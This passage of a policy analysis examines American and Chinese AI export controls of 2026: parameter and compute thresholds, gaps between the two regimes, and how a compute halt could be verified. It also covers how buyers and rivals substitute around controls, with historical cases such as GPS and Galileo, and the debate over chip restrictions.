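A model can also exceed the parameter limit while staying well below the limit on training compute. Many large models use only a small part of their parameters for each token of text, and training takes roughly six operations per parameter in use per token. For example, a hypothetical model with 2.8 trillion parameters that uses 50 billion at a time and trains on 40 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, an eighth of the compute limit. The ministries might want both limits for this reason, although a developer could still avoid the parameter limit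 by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters.

Neither number measures how dangerous a model is. Kimi K3, for example, exceeds the parameter limit but failed the hardest hacking tests in July. The entries on malicious code and software flaws more directly address the harm that worries both governments, but officials would have to test a model to apply them.

### The gaps between the two controls

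Mayer Brown stresses that the American order of June 2026 covered access to the models as well as the models themselves. Beijing has concentrated on controlling transfers of the underlying technology and has not restricted online access.

| What a foreign user might do | US order of June 2026 | China's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Use the model online | Licence needed | Free |
| Install a private copy on its own servers | Licence needed | Licence needed if the model is restricted |
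| Download newly published weights | Not covered (both models were closed) | Free once published; the developer gets an automatic licence |
| Keep running weights published earlier | Not covered | Free |

If both controls were in force at once, a criminal whom Anthropic had turned away could still open an account with a Chinese developer. An intelligence service that would never send its plans to a Chinese server could run Kimi K3 on its own machines. Both would have a substitute, though not the best American model.

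Beijing's exemption for online access is easier to defend than the draft's automatic licence for publishing model weights. Beijing can order a Chinese developer to close the accounts of customers who misuse a model, but it can't cut off users once the weights are public. If the aim is to keep dangerous capabilities from criminals, the automatic licence is the larger gap. To close it, officials would have to test each restricted model before publication and refuse permission for the few that failed.

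### What Beijing wants

Chinese officials describe the revision as routine. The ministry's spokesperson said it was not aimed at any country and would prevent misuse while protecting normal exchange. The spokesperson also promised to remove technologies from the list as they become outdated. Analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) said China used to import most of its technology and now exports it too, so it needs to stop core technologies from leaking out.

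A second reading comes from 荣, who thinks the Manus affair did much to turn case-by-case intervention into a standing rule. Manus, a start-up that developed an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed that December to buy it for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Chinese regulators began investigating within two weeks and blocked the deal in April 2026, and it was abandoned in August.

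Others see the list as preparation for a contest with Washington. 荣 also describes it as a bargaining chip for talks on international AI rules. A column in The Straits Times, *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), argues that Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the supply of open models, although it is not doing so. On the Chinese side, 玉渊谭天 partly supports this view, saying that the system will let officials intercept particular transfers and will give China more influence over global rules.

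The details fit the Manus reading best. Companies have to register when ownership, licences or control pass to foreigners, which is how a rival would acquire a Chinese company's technology. The same catalogue also covers solar panels and cell therapies, which have nothing to do with hacking. The ban on exporting malicious-code technology suggests that officials also worry about misuse, but a government concerned mainly with misuse probably wouldn't have made it so easy to publish a powerful model.

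Beijing may not have settled on one aim. Two months before the October draft, Webster (2026) wrote in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese leaders insisted on both openness and control and had not decided how to balance them. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for open-source cooperation in the first of four points and for security and controllability in the second. The draft leaves the balance open, because it gives officials notice of important transfers without yet requiring them to refuse many.

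A better test will come when a Chinese developer wants to publish a model that can reliably break into well-defended systems. If officials block its release, that will show they take misuse seriously enough to give up some of the influence open models bring. Washington would then have a partner for at least one kind of control.

### Could two governments stop a capability from emerging?

All of these measures deal with the spread of existing models. Stopping a new capability from emerging would require the United States and China to restrict their own developers too. Together they have authority over every developer at or near the frontier and over most of the world's AI compute. If both agreed to a halt and kept to it, no other country could quickly take their place.

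Most detailed proposals for a halt work by limiting training compute, because officials can find and count chips, unlike ideas. A draft treaty that MIRI published in November 2025 would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, monitor smaller ones down to 10^22, and supervise every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. It would also restrict research into better training methods.

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a large training run typically gets about 40 per cent of that. The table shows how long a run would take at that speed.

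| Size of training run | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | 495 years | 8 years | 29 days |
| 10^24 operations | 5 years | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10^22 operations | 18 days | 7 hours | 4 minutes |

Under a cap of 10^24 operations, inspectors could ignore a university laboratory with a dozen chips, which would need more than five years to exceed the cap, whereas a company with 1,000 chips could exceed it in a month.

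To verify a halt, each government would need to know how many chips the other has, where they are and what they are doing. Production records are a good start, since few factories make advanced chips and memory. But Epoch AI's high and low estimates of the chips smuggled into China differ by about 1.3 million H100-equivalents. If inspectors relied on the low estimate and the high one were correct, they would miss enough chips to complete a run of 10^26 operations in little more than two days, provided somebody could connect them all.

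Satellite images can help find large clusters but allow only imprecise measurements, as with Huawei's site at Horinger. They would be of little use for finding 1,000 chips, which draw less than two megawatts and fit inside an ordinary data centre.

Inspectors would also have to tell training from ordinary use, because the same chips do both. They could enter the buildings and examine records of the work, but companies would worry about trade secrets and armed forces would refuse to open their clusters. Limiting the connections between groups of chips would partly solve this, because a large training run has to move far more data between them than most customer requests do. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing what the chips were computing. But developers would look for ways to train over slower connections, so inspectors would need to keep up with their methods.

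The most serious objection to a halt of this kind is that the compute needed for a given result keeps falling. If it falls tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take 10^24 in two years and 10^22 in four. Sixteen chips could then train it in less than three weeks. At the slower rate of threefold a year, the fall to 10^22 would take a little over eight years.

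Supporters of a halt reply that governments can lower the cap as methods improve, and that the halt itself should slow the improvement. The measured rates of improvement come from a period when researchers could publish freely and test ideas on ever more chips. Some of the largest known gains in efficiency appear only in large training runs, so researchers restricted to small ones might not discover the next such gain.

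Slowing the research is a better response than lowering the cap. Each time governments lower the cap, they have to watch more and smaller clusters, including many used for medicine or weather forecasting. Limits on research avoid that problem, but they are harder to enforce than limits on chips. Two cooperating governments could plausibly delay a capability that still requires tens of thousands of chips, perhaps by a few years, but they could not promise to block it permanently.

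The United States and China are far from trying this. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that in September they set up a dialogue and a channel for communicating about advanced AI incidents. They had also agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*, saw the planned dialogue as a sign that the rivalry was changing rather than easing, with both governments tightening control over frontier AI.

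A narrower agreement would be easier to check. Each government could promise that its developers will not publish the weights of any model that passes an agreed hacking test until software companies have had, say, 90 days to use it for repairs. A secret training run is hard to find, but everyone can see when a developer publishes a model, and both governments could then test it. Testing a model for danger also takes far fewer chips than the tens of thousands needed to train a leading one, according to 玉渊谭天. The agreement would not limit what either country's intelligence services built in secret, but it would give both countries time to repair software they share, which makes it more realistic than a halt.

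### Countries without frontier developers

Some countries, such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, have no frontier developer but are essential to chipmaking. Their governments could help enforce a halt by limiting the supply of new chips, and the chipmakers' sales records would help inspectors work out how many chips exist. Washington and Beijing would struggle to verify an agreement without these countries.

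Countries that host data centres have a different kind of influence. If the United States and China restricted training at home, developers might try to rent chips in Malaysia or Brazil. The host government could require data-centre operators to identify large customers and report unusually large training runs. The operators might lose some business, but the government would have a better case when it asked Washington for chip licences.

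Most countries are only buyers, and they have reason to dislike a joint control. While the American and Chinese governments compete, a country refused by one can turn to the other. In the two-government example, these countries are the market worth 10 points, and an agreement between the suppliers would leave them with neither model. According to The Straits Times, start-ups and research institutions that have built their work on Chinese open models are especially exposed.

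A buyer country can reduce the risk by keeping open models in reserve, as Woodward and Rogoyski recommend. The Chinese draft does not apply to weights that are already public. A small country and its neighbours might share the hardware needed to run these models. For closed models, a government could demand in its contracts that suppliers give several months' notice before withdrawing, though a supplier's own government can override such a promise.

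Beijing is also offering better terms on technology exports to countries that join the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body it has promoted. Xinhua reports that members will get more support for exports related to training, sharing technology and making common rules. The offer may help countries that cannot develop such technology themselves, but it also gives them a reason to side with China when those rules are written. Beijing has not said which restricted technologies members could obtain.

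If the United States and China wanted a joint control to last, they would have to offer other countries something in return. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty promised countries access to civilian nuclear technology if they gave up nuclear weapons. A comparable agreement on AI could guarantee that hospitals, banks and software maintainers in every country can use the restricted models through approved accounts. The Commerce Department's letter of 26 June, which let listed organisations use Mythos 5 again, is a small precedent. A country with such a guarantee would have less reason to host a developer trying to escape the control.

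## Watching for buyers and rivals who work around the control

When a government cuts off one customer, other customers realise that it could cut them off too. Some start buying from a second supplier. Rivals gain sales that help pay for better products, and governments fund alternatives that would otherwise have looked like a waste of money. This is induced substitution, in which a control gives people a reason to create or adopt the substitutes that weaken it. Officials who test for substitutes only on the day a control begins will miss the many that appear later.

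### Satellite navigation

The American military built the Global Positioning System (GPS), whose satellites broadcast signals that let a receiver work out where it is. Until May 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, so an ordinary user's position could be wrong by about 100 metres while American forces had a precise signal. Users worked around this by placing a receiver at a known location, where it could measure the error and broadcast a correction to nearby ships. The US Coast Guard spent public money running a network of these receivers to correct the error the military had added.

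European governments worried more about losing GPS altogether, since their airlines and telephone networks were coming to rely on a system run by a foreign military. President Clinton ended the deliberate errors in 2000, but the United States could have restored them at any time. In December 2001 the deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, wrote to European defence ministers objecting to Galileo, the European Union's planned alternative. The EU approved it the following March. In 2007 the United States announced that its next generation of satellites would be unable to degrade the civilian signal, but by then Europe had launched a test satellite. Galileo began its first services in December 2016.

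Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, partly because the United States might cut off its access to GPS, though it never did, and partly to create work for the European space industry.

China approved its own satellite navigation system, BeiDou, in 1994. In 1996 it fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan, and a retired Chinese officer later said that the army had lost track of two of them because of a GPS disruption. Nobody has confirmed that the United States caused one. The incident may have strengthened support for BeiDou, but it cannot have started the project. BeiDou's global network was complete in 2020, 26 years after its approval.

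A buyer's decision to pay for an alternative resembles buying insurance. Suppose a country would lose *L* if a supplier cut it off, thinks the chance of this in any year is *p*, and could maintain an alternative for *c* a year. The alternative is worth paying for when

pL > c

With a loss of €10 billion and a yearly cost of €500 million, the country should pay once *p* exceeds 5 per cent. If a single order raised its officials' estimate of *p* from 2 to 10 per cent, it would change their decision, even if the supplier's government lifted the order within weeks. Published rules and guarantees of access lower *p* only if buyers believe them.

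Europe went on building Galileo after American policy became friendlier. The EU approved most of the public funding for its satellites only after the American announcement of 2007. Most new phones now use several navigation systems at once, so their owners would barely notice the loss of GPS. Customers who switch AI models can return within days, and some probably will if the original is better. But a chip factory, like a satellite network, takes years to build, and once it exists its owners are unlikely to abandon it just because a foreign government relaxes its policy.

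### Product launches after the June order

The Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026 took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser list three launches that followed and say that none was a coincidence. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen a day later, and the Japanese company Sakana AI advertised a product as free of export-control risk.

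The order may have influenced when Z.ai launched GLM-5.2, but it cannot have caused the company to build the model, because nobody can train such a model overnight. Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* notes that Z.ai gave paying subscribers access on Saturday 13 June, an unusual day for a launch, and published the weights only on 16 June. The article suggests that Z.ai was taking advantage of a separate grievance against Anthropic, over hidden safeguards that affected AI researchers.

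Z.ai used the order in its marketing. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, quotes the company saying that "frontier intelligence should not belong to only a few people". Its shares rose by more than 30 per cent on the Monday, taking their gain since January to more than 800 per cent. But most of that gain came before the order, and investors were reacting to a strong new model as well as to a competitor's trouble.

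Rio's model must also have been nearly finished when the order arrived, since the city published it two days later. Sakana did not launch its product, Fugu, until 22 June, but Noqta reports that a trial with outside users had begun on 25 April, seven weeks before the order.

Fugu is a language model that divides a task among other companies' models and combines their work. In its announcement, *Sakana Fugu*, Sakana AI offered "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". If one supplier withdraws its model, Fugu can send the work to another. But Sakana says the models Fugu draws on include American closed models, and it was still planning to add more open models and models of its own. Fugu would therefore keep working well after an order against one American company, but much less well after an order against all of them.

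Some buyers reacted in ways that would still leave them dependent on the US government. Gordon reports that Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI for help with cyber defence. That would protect Japan against a decision by Anthropic, but the US government also has power over OpenAI, as OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 soon showed.

The order's most plausible commercial effect was to give rivals 18 days without competition from Fable 5. Interconnects argued at the time that GLM-5.2 had a chance to win the cheaper part of the market while Anthropic's best model was unavailable. Customers who found GLM-5.2 good enough had less reason to pay for Fable 5 when it returned. Measuring this effect would require records of what the same customers bought before, during and after the shutdown, which the companies have not published.

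Chinese models were already popular before the order. In the preceding week, according to Gordon, the four most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter all came from Chinese companies. Price was an obvious reason, since a million output tokens cost $3.48 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 with Fable 5.

### Governments' reactions

European politicians responded within days. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes French, Finnish and German politicians who wanted Europe to depend less on American technology. On 15 June, the French AI and Digital Council published *Dependence Day?* (2026), with proposals for greater European autonomy. A European Commission spokesperson said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

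The Commission had published its main response before the order. Its Technological Sovereignty Package of 3 June covers chips, cloud computing, AI and open-source software, and aims to attract €422 billion in investment over ten years. One of its proposed laws would triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. Nolan notes that the Commission had not decided how to finance the package, and that only about a tenth of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European control.

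Much of the spending elsewhere also began before the order. In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) counts 46 countries putting public money into about 135 AI projects of their own. Governments plan such projects over months or years, so few can have begun because of an order less than three weeks old. South Korea, for example, had already launched a state-backed competition to develop Korean-language models.

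The valuation of Mistral, Europe's best-known model developer, offers a rough check on the order's effect. Four days after the order, Nolan reported that the French company was in talks to raise money at a valuation of $23.2 billion. Constantin (2026), in *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*, gives its September valuation as €21 billion, which at June's exchange rate is about $24.4 billion, or 5 per cent more. The first figure may already reflect some of the order's effect, but investors do not seem to have concluded over the summer that Mistral was worth much more.

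European experts disagreed about what to do next. The Decoder quotes Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich, who wanted an "Airbus moment", meaning joint European investment in models, chips and efficient computing. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not build models to compete with Mythos or Fable 5. Röttger would secure access through contracts and data-centre investments, backed by credible threats over trade.

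In *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, Shamir (2026) found that the controls did modest immediate damage because other models could do most of the same work, and correctly predicted that access would return. For the longer term, Shamir suggests that Europe host data centres for American developers, who are short of computing power. Anthropic, for example, had agreed to pay xAI, a direct competitor, $1.25 billion a month to rent computing power.

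Hosting would give Europe bargaining power but not control. The June order applied to Anthropic as an American company, so it would also have applied to a model on servers in Frankfurt. European governments could discourage Washington from ordering a shutdown, for example by threatening the developer's access to those servers, but they could not prevent it from doing so.

Some reactions favored closer ties with American suppliers. Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window* describes a letter in which Austria's digital minister urged the EU to invite Anthropic to establish itself in Europe. By September the EU had gained access to Anthropic's most powerful model, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). A buyer who fears losing a product may ask for better access to it while also looking for a substitute.

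Four months after the order, Europe had still not agreed to build frontier models. Constantin reports that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, warned in October that Europe would get "leftovers" if it gave up, while the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, argued that the gains come from using such models. Mistral planned to increase its computing capacity sixfold within a year. That plan is better evidence of a response to the order than a speech is, though a company in a growing market might have expanded anyway.

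Kerry, who was acting US commerce secretary when Edward Snowden revealed American surveillance of foreigners' internet traffic in 2013, expects distrust over the June order to last, as it did then. The EU's highest court has since struck down two agreements on sending Europeans' data to the United States. But Nolan reports that the EU still relies on foreign companies for 70 per cent of its cloud computing, so distrust can last more than a decade without leading to a substitute that most customers prefer. The June order is more likely to lead to one for AI models, because a company can switch models far more easily than it can move all its data and software to another cloud.

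### The case that denial backfires

Graylin and Rosenwasser think Washington made the same mistake with models as with chips. They argue that three years of chip restrictions failed to create a lasting gap, and may have forced China to build a cheaper and more self-sufficient set of technologies, which it then gave away. As evidence, they say Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among its top models in 2026.

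This argument has a plausible mechanism. A developer with few chips has a strong reason to make its models run efficiently. It may also struggle to serve foreign customers from its own data centres, so it can gain influence by publishing the weights and letting others provide the hardware. But Alibaba and other Chinese companies also had commercial reasons to publish, such as attracting programmers, and Meta, which had no shortage of chips, had published strong models in the United States.

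The OpenRouter figures are weaker evidence than the size of the change suggests:

- The first figure is a share of traffic, while the second covers only the top models. If those models carried 70 per cent of all traffic, and Chinese models had 30 per cent of the rest, the Chinese share of the total would be 52 per cent.
- OpenRouter's customers are mostly programmers who want to compare models and prices. Its figures leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, as well as those that run a downloaded model themselves.
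- The figures count tokens, not money. If every Chinese token cost $3.48 per million and every other token cost $50, a 61 per cent share of tokens would be about 10 per cent of spending. Most American models cost less than Fable 5, so the real share would be higher, but still well below 61 per cent.

The figures also cannot show that the June order caused the change. Sureka reports that in the first two weeks of June, Chinese models in OpenRouter's top 20 processed 67 per cent of the two countries' combined tokens, twice the American share. Almost all of that period came before the order.

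Graylin and Rosenwasser's argument about trust does not depend on these numbers. Hundreds of millions of people use American models, and their governments and employers now know that access can disappear overnight. Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers to use open-weight models so that they could control their own fate. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* describes the policy that follows from this worry, which is to export American technology so widely that it becomes the global standard. Opponents of this policy would keep the best technology at home because they assume that nobody else will soon match it.

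### Did chip controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

China was trying to make its own chips well before October 2022. It set up a national investment fund for the industry in 2014, and its 2015 plan, *Made in China 2025*, aimed for domestic companies to supply 70 per cent of important components and materials by 2025. The United States gave it more reason to hurry by cutting off the telecoms companies ZTE in 2018 and Huawei in 2019. Gordon writes that the drive for self-sufficiency picked up again after the 2022 controls, which is consistent with both sides of the argument.

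Chinese regulators have since discouraged companies from buying American chips that Washington allows them to buy. In September 2025 China's internet regulator reportedly told technology companies not to buy Nvidia's AI chips, according to Mint's *Sparring over chips* (2025). In December President Trump decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, partly to make Huawei compete with American chips in its home market. Hindustan Times' *US says China outfoxing it by rejecting Nvidia chips* (2025) reports that David Sacks, the White House adviser who had backed the plan, soon said China had understood the strategy and was rejecting the chip.

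By November 2026, hundreds of thousands of H200s sat unused in Hong Kong because Beijing would not allow them into mainland China, according to CNews' *Парадоксы мировой чиповой войны. Сотни тысяч дефицитных GPU Nvidia зависли в Гонконге* (2026). Nvidia's sales in the previous quarter imply only about 80,000, so some of the chips may have come from earlier sales, or one of the figures may be wrong. Either way, chips that Washington had licensed did not necessarily add to China's computing power.

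Graylin and Rosenwasser take Beijing's attitude to the H200 as a sign that China is not racing to build the most capable AI regardless of the consequences. It could equally be part of a longer race, since a government that expects Washington to change its mind again might accept slower progress now in return for a chip industry that nobody can cut off. As with Galileo, easing the restriction did not persuade Beijing to depend on the American product again.

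Chinese buyers still want American chips, whatever their government prefers. AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026) describes an October purchase by a university with close ties to the army. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Huawei's output this year is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, which helps explain the demand.

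This shortage is the best evidence against the claim that chip controls have already defeated themselves. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and benefits from their shortage, but the production figures support its main point. Some Chinese models now use domestic chips. James (2026), in *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*, describes GLM-5.2 as powered by Huawei hardware, which shows that Huawei's chips are useful but doesn't show that China has enough of them.

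The controls have drawbacks even if they work. China retaliated by restricting exports of critical minerals. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* puts the disruption to chip companies such as Nvidia, ASML and Samsung at hundreds of billions of dollars, and argues that lost revenue will reduce their research for years. The estimate seems high, at least for Nvidia, which has been able to sell nearly everything it makes to other customers. Lost revenue is more worrying for equipment makers, because Chinese factories were among their largest buyers and now have a reason to help local competitors improve.

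Comparing industries might help show how much the controls hastened Chinese production. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that China leads in batteries and refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths. It built those industries without a foreign government cutting off its supplies, so subsidies and a large home market can produce a strong Chinese industry by themselves. If the controls had a large effect, Chinese suppliers should have improved faster in the restricted kinds of chipmaking equipment than in similar unrestricted kinds. Researchers could check this using customers' orders and the equipment's measured performance.

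The controls probably brought some Chinese investment forward while still leaving China short of chips. Suppose China would have matched foreign AI chips in 2040 without controls and will do so in 2035 with them. The controls keep it short until 2035, but American companies lose their advantage five years early. A government should accept that trade-off if it thinks the next few years of AI development will be decisive, but not if it cares more about long-term influence over China's technology.

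### Restricting models while selling chips

In June, the US government was restricting Anthropic's models while allowing H200 sales to China. Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, quoted by Politis, called this combination "a gift to China" because China would get the chips it needed to develop its own version of Fable 5. *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) includes a similar complaint that Canadians had lost access to the models while the chips used to make them could still go to China.

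Khan, Graylin and Rosenwasser agree that the model ban was a mistake, but they disagree about chips. Graylin and Rosenwasser call the chip controls a cautionary tale and want American models to remain open to the world. Khan's criticism implies that the United States should restrict chip exports while allowing its models to be sold abroad.

Khan's position fits the difference in how long models and chips take to replace. A foreign company that loses Fable 5 can use another model the same afternoon, so a ban quickly sends money to rivals. A Chinese developer that cannot buy Nvidia chips has to wait years for Huawei to make enough of its own. Selling the chips also shortens any delay from a model ban, because the target can use them to train a replacement. The main exception is a model with a dangerous ability that no substitute has yet. Restricting that model for a few months could be worthwhile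 even though it upsets customers, especially if defenders keep their access.

Beijing refused to let the H200s in, so China benefited less from them than Khan feared. American policy has also moved closer to Khan's position since then. The Commerce Department lifted the model controls on 30 June and tightened the chip rules in November, the same week that Reuters reported that Nvidia had halted shipments.

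### What to track

Officials can tighten a failing control if the target is getting the restricted product through a gap and still has no good substitute. They can narrow it if it is driving away customers who were never the target. They should withdraw it if the target can do the same task without the product.

Dent (2026), in *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test*, explains that the November chip rules tightened controls on chips rerouted through other countries, rented computing power and advanced chips that foreign factories make for Chinese designers. Dent sees the next gap in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where American chips are arriving in data centres whose owners have extensive ties with China. Closing it would mean checking who owns the companies that rent those chips. Stricter checks would also make these two wealthy governments more aware that they depend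 on Washington's permission, and they might then spend more on alternatives.

To recognise such effects, officials need to record each indicator before the control begins. Otherwise they may blame the control for a change that was already happening, as with the rise of Chinese models on OpenRouter, or miss one that it caused.

| Indicator | Reading that would show the control failing | Choice |
|---|---|---|
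| Success of the best uncontrolled model at the restricted task | High enough for the target's purpose | Withdraw |
| Restricted chips that the target smuggles or rents | More computing power a year than its own factories supply | Tighten |
| The target's own chip production | Its developers choose domestic chips even when they are free to buy foreign ones | Narrow to the machines and parts it still cannot make |
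| Spending by customers outside the target group | Moves to foreign rivals faster than before the control and does not return | Narrow |
| Public money for alternatives | Governments sign contracts and start building, beyond what they had already planned | Narrow, with guaranteed access for allies |

China may be close to the second reading. Epoch AI's middle estimate of the chips smuggled into the country through 2025 equals three quarters of Huawei's expected production for 2026, although the estimate covers several years and excludes rented chips. For the third, officials should watch what Chinese developers do when they have a choice, because Beijing's refusal to admit the H200s could otherwise be mistaken for proof that developers there don't need them.

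If the indicators conflict, officials should first check whether the target already has a model that can do the job. If it does, tightening the control makes no sense.
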